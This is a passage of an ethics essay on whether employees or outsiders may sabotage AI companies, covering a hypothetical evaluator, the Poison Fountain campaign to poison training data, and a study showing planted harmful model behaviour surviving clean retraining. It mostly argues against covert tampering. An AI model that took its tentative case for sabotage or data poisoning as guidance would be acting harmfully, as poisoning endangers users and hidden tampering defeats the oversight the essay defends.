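The evaluator could take twice as long over the tests the company wants finished before the release, which is nine days away, and say she was double-checking. This might postpone the release by a week. But her manager might give the tests to a colleague or go ahead without them, and nobody outside the company would know there had been a dispute.

A delay is useful only if somebody uses the time. Suppose the evaluator has written to the Attorney General, whose staff need another week to respond. She would then be delaying the release so that a public authority could decide about it, which is easier to defend than deciding herself. A week's delay also does little harm, which counts in its favour under Delmas's constraints.

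But she would have to lie to her manager every day, and evaluators are valuable mainly because people can believe what they say about their tests. If the Attorney General's staff later asked why these tests took so long, she would have to lie to them too or admit that she had deceived her employer, and either would make her a worse witness.

A better way to gain the time is to tell her manager in writing that she will not finish the tests until she has seen the evidence for the changed result. The company might dismiss or replace her, but her objection would be on record, and her manager could settle the matter by showing her the later tests. If those tests exist and she works slowly in secret instead, she will delay the release unnecessarily and never find out.

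### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, a public campaign to damage AI systems, began in January 2026. It asks website owners to help corrupt the data that AI companies collect for training, according to Futurism, which drew on reporting by the technology news site The Register. On the project's website, its members say they agree with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, that machine intelligence threatens the human species. In response, they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An anonymous insider told The Register that the technology had spread too widely for anyone to stop it and that "what's left is weapons".

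The same insider said that the project's members work for major American AI companies. That claim rests on one unnamed person.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public report that Poison Fountain has damaged a model. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, an opinion piece about such efforts in general, points out that AI companies filter and review their data before training on it. In *Poison Fountain*, a discussion that atomic128 started on Hacker News, several readers expected the companies to remove the corrupted material easily. These are weak sources, and a company that had suffered damage might not announce it, so outsiders cannot be sure that the project failed.

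Poison Fountain asks outsiders to act on their own websites, so it is not sabotage of an employer from within, even if its members do work for AI companies. These outsiders have made no promises to an AI company and deceive no colleagues. The campaign has also announced itself and given its reasons, so people can dispute them. This gives it some of what Lai calls anonymous publicity, which an engineer who secretly damaged her employer's model would lack.

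Poison Fountain is still hard to justify. It targets AI systems in general, including those of careful developers, based on a disputed forecast. The insider's own reasoning also counts against it, because if nobody can stop the technology, damaging some models will not remove the threat. One Hacker News reader suggested that a period of worse AI would at least give people time for "real action". This aim is coherent, but its defenders would need evidence that the damage would delay the technology and that somebody would use the time well.

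### When sabotage might be justified

The arguments of Delmas, Lai and Brennan can support sabotage in at least one imaginable case. Suppose a company is an hour away from publishing the weights of a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The directors know this and have hidden the test results, and an engineer has heard them say so. He has warned a regulator, whose staff cannot act before the morning. Nobody can recall the weights once they are public. The engineer can delay publication for a day without affecting any system that people use, and he intends to explain himself the next morning.

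Delmas's Samaritan duty gives the engineer a reason to act, since many people may be in danger and he can help them without harming anyone. On Lai's view, the burden of the delay counts for less because it falls mainly on directors who knowingly did wrong. Brennan's conditions also seem to hold: the threat is grave and imminent, and the engineer has good evidence of it and no other way to prevent it. Even Greenawalt might approve, because the engineer comes forward so soon. It would be hard to argue that he should have let the company publish.

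This verdict depends heavily on what the engineer knows. Most employees would have to estimate both the danger and the directors' guilt. They would also usually have more than an hour, so they could contact a regulator, an outside evaluator or a reporter. An employee would have less reason to stop a release by force if the company could withdraw the model later.

Sabotage also has to work, and a company that mistakes it for a technical fault will repair the fault and carry on. A one-day delay is enough in the example because the regulator is ready to act in the morning. Otherwise the engineer would have to interfere repeatedly, with a growing risk of hurting somebody or being caught. Under Delmas's test of necessity, a leak that would probably start an investigation is therefore preferable to sabotage that would probably cause a short delay.

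### What sabotage could cost

Whether sabotage is proportionate depends partly on harms that nobody seems to have measured. No well-documented case of principled sabotage inside an AI company appears to be public, so most of the evidence comes from other kinds of cases.

The danger to users has the best support. TechRadar's writer worries about AI systems in hospitals and banks, and imagines a medical assistant that gives excellent advice except about one condition. There is experimental evidence that such damage could last. *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a study in which researchers from Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic found that harmful behaviour planted in a model could survive later training on clean data and stay hidden in ordinary use.

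A saboteur who corrupts a model therefore cannot assume that the company will find the damage before it hurts someone. Injuries to patients would count in full, however guilty the company's directors were, because the patients have done nothing wrong. Delaying an unreleased model avoids this danger, but people who would have benefited from it have to wait.

The claim that sabotage would mostly slow careful companies, and so help less careful rivals, is largely conjecture. Its main support is Amodei's account of why people join Anthropic, and he has an interest in giving it. A rival's gain would also depend on how far behind it was and how long the delay lasted.

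The damage to safety work would depend on what the saboteur did. If she altered test results, any safeguard her colleagues based on them would be unreliable. If she corrupted a model, her colleagues might spend months trying to explain behaviour she had planted, though this is speculation. If she only delayed a release, safety researchers might gain some time. Discussing Poison Fountain, a Hacker News reader worried more broadly that developers would carry on anyway and their models would become less safe.

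Companies that discovered sabotage would probably watch their staff more closely. The evidence is indirect and mostly concerns leaks, such as a report that OpenAI built a custom version of ChatGPT to trace them. In a far more extreme case that Scott describes, Soviet peasants around 1930 hid, sold or destroyed produce that the state wanted, and Stalin responded by forcing them onto collective farms. Scott puts the deaths that followed at ten million or more. No company has that kind of power, so the comparison shows only that covert resistance can provoke tighter control. At an AI company, tighter control would be especially bad for future whistleblowers, who need to speak to a reporter or keep a document without their managers noticing.

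The loss of trust in safety staff is also conjecture, but it is plausible. OpenAI has fired three safety researchers over disputed accusations that they shared confidential information. If a company caught a safety researcher tampering with its systems, managers could dismiss the next alarming test result as more sabotage, even if it came from an honest evaluator. They might also deny safety staff access to the models they are supposed to test.

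Speculative harms should not rule out sabotage in every case. The engineer with an hour left should not let the weights go out just because his company might later buy more monitoring software. But most employees would be weighing these harms against an equally speculative benefit, and many of the harms would fall on people who had no say in the decision.

### Informing and obstructing

Other people can examine leaked information. When Reuters published Meta's chatbot policy, Meta could confirm that the document was real and state attorneys general could decide what to do about it. If a later test corrected a leaked result, the company can publish that test. The public can also accept the leaker's facts and still think she exaggerated the danger.

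When tampering is hidden, people do not know that anyone has acted, so they have nothing to check or answer. The company looks for a fault in its equipment, and no colleague can tell the saboteur if she is mistaken. If she is right, the public still does not know about the danger, and the managers who concealed it can do the same with their next model. Sabotage can therefore delay a release without exposing the deception, whereas a leak may help someone stop the next release even if it comes too late to stop the current one.

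Informing people is not always better than obstructing, since leaking a model's weights could do far more permanent harm than delaying a release by a day. Obstruction can also inform people, as when workers strike openly or the engineer explains in the morning why he stopped publication. Hidden tampering is harder to defend because the saboteur takes a decision away from other people and hides that she has done so.

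Observers cannot tell principled tampering from malicious tampering either. An engineer worried about safety, a rival's spy and an employee angry about his bonus might all do the same damage, and none of them has given a reason. A sensible company therefore has to treat all tampering as an attack. A spy who is caught can claim he was worried about safety, so an engineer who honestly gives that explanation will sound much the same.

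People may distrust anonymous saboteurs even when the saboteurs publish their reasons. In the discussion that atomic128 began, one reader hinted that industry insiders with shares in the leading AI companies might want to protect those companies from competition. Another suggested that Poison Fountain might be a disguised way to gather training data. Neither offered evidence, but the project's members cannot easily rebut such suspicions while anonymous.

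A saboteur could leave an unsigned note explaining what she did and why. People would then at least know that somebody had acted, and could discuss whether she was right. But anyone can write such a note, and readers cannot verify it without evidence. If she has evidence, she could usually send it to someone without sabotaging anything.

### If the evaluator tampers

The evaluator still has nine days to use lawful channels, so she doesn't need to tamper with the company's systems. Brennan also requires her to have a justified belief that the threat is real, and her manager's refusal to discuss the result is grounds for suspicion but not proof.

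Suppose she makes the release fail anyway. The company's engineers might repair the system in two days and release the model with her result still misstated. If investigators traced the damage to her, the company could call her a saboteur whose tests nobody should trust. Her sabotage would then give people a reason to ignore her honest measurement, which was the best evidence anyone had of the danger.

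Her case would be much stronger if, on the last evening, the company were about to publish the model's weights and nobody had answered her. She would face an irreversible harm, like the engineer, but unlike him she would not know whether her company was deceiving anyone, since later tests might have shown that the model was safe. The possible harm is so great that she might still reasonably think a one-day interruption worth the risk of being wrong.

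If she did interrupt the release, she should tell the company and the Attorney General at once and give them her evidence. Someone could then show her the later tests, if they exist, and the company could publish a day late. If she disguised the interruption as a fault, the company would probably fix it and publish without answering her question.
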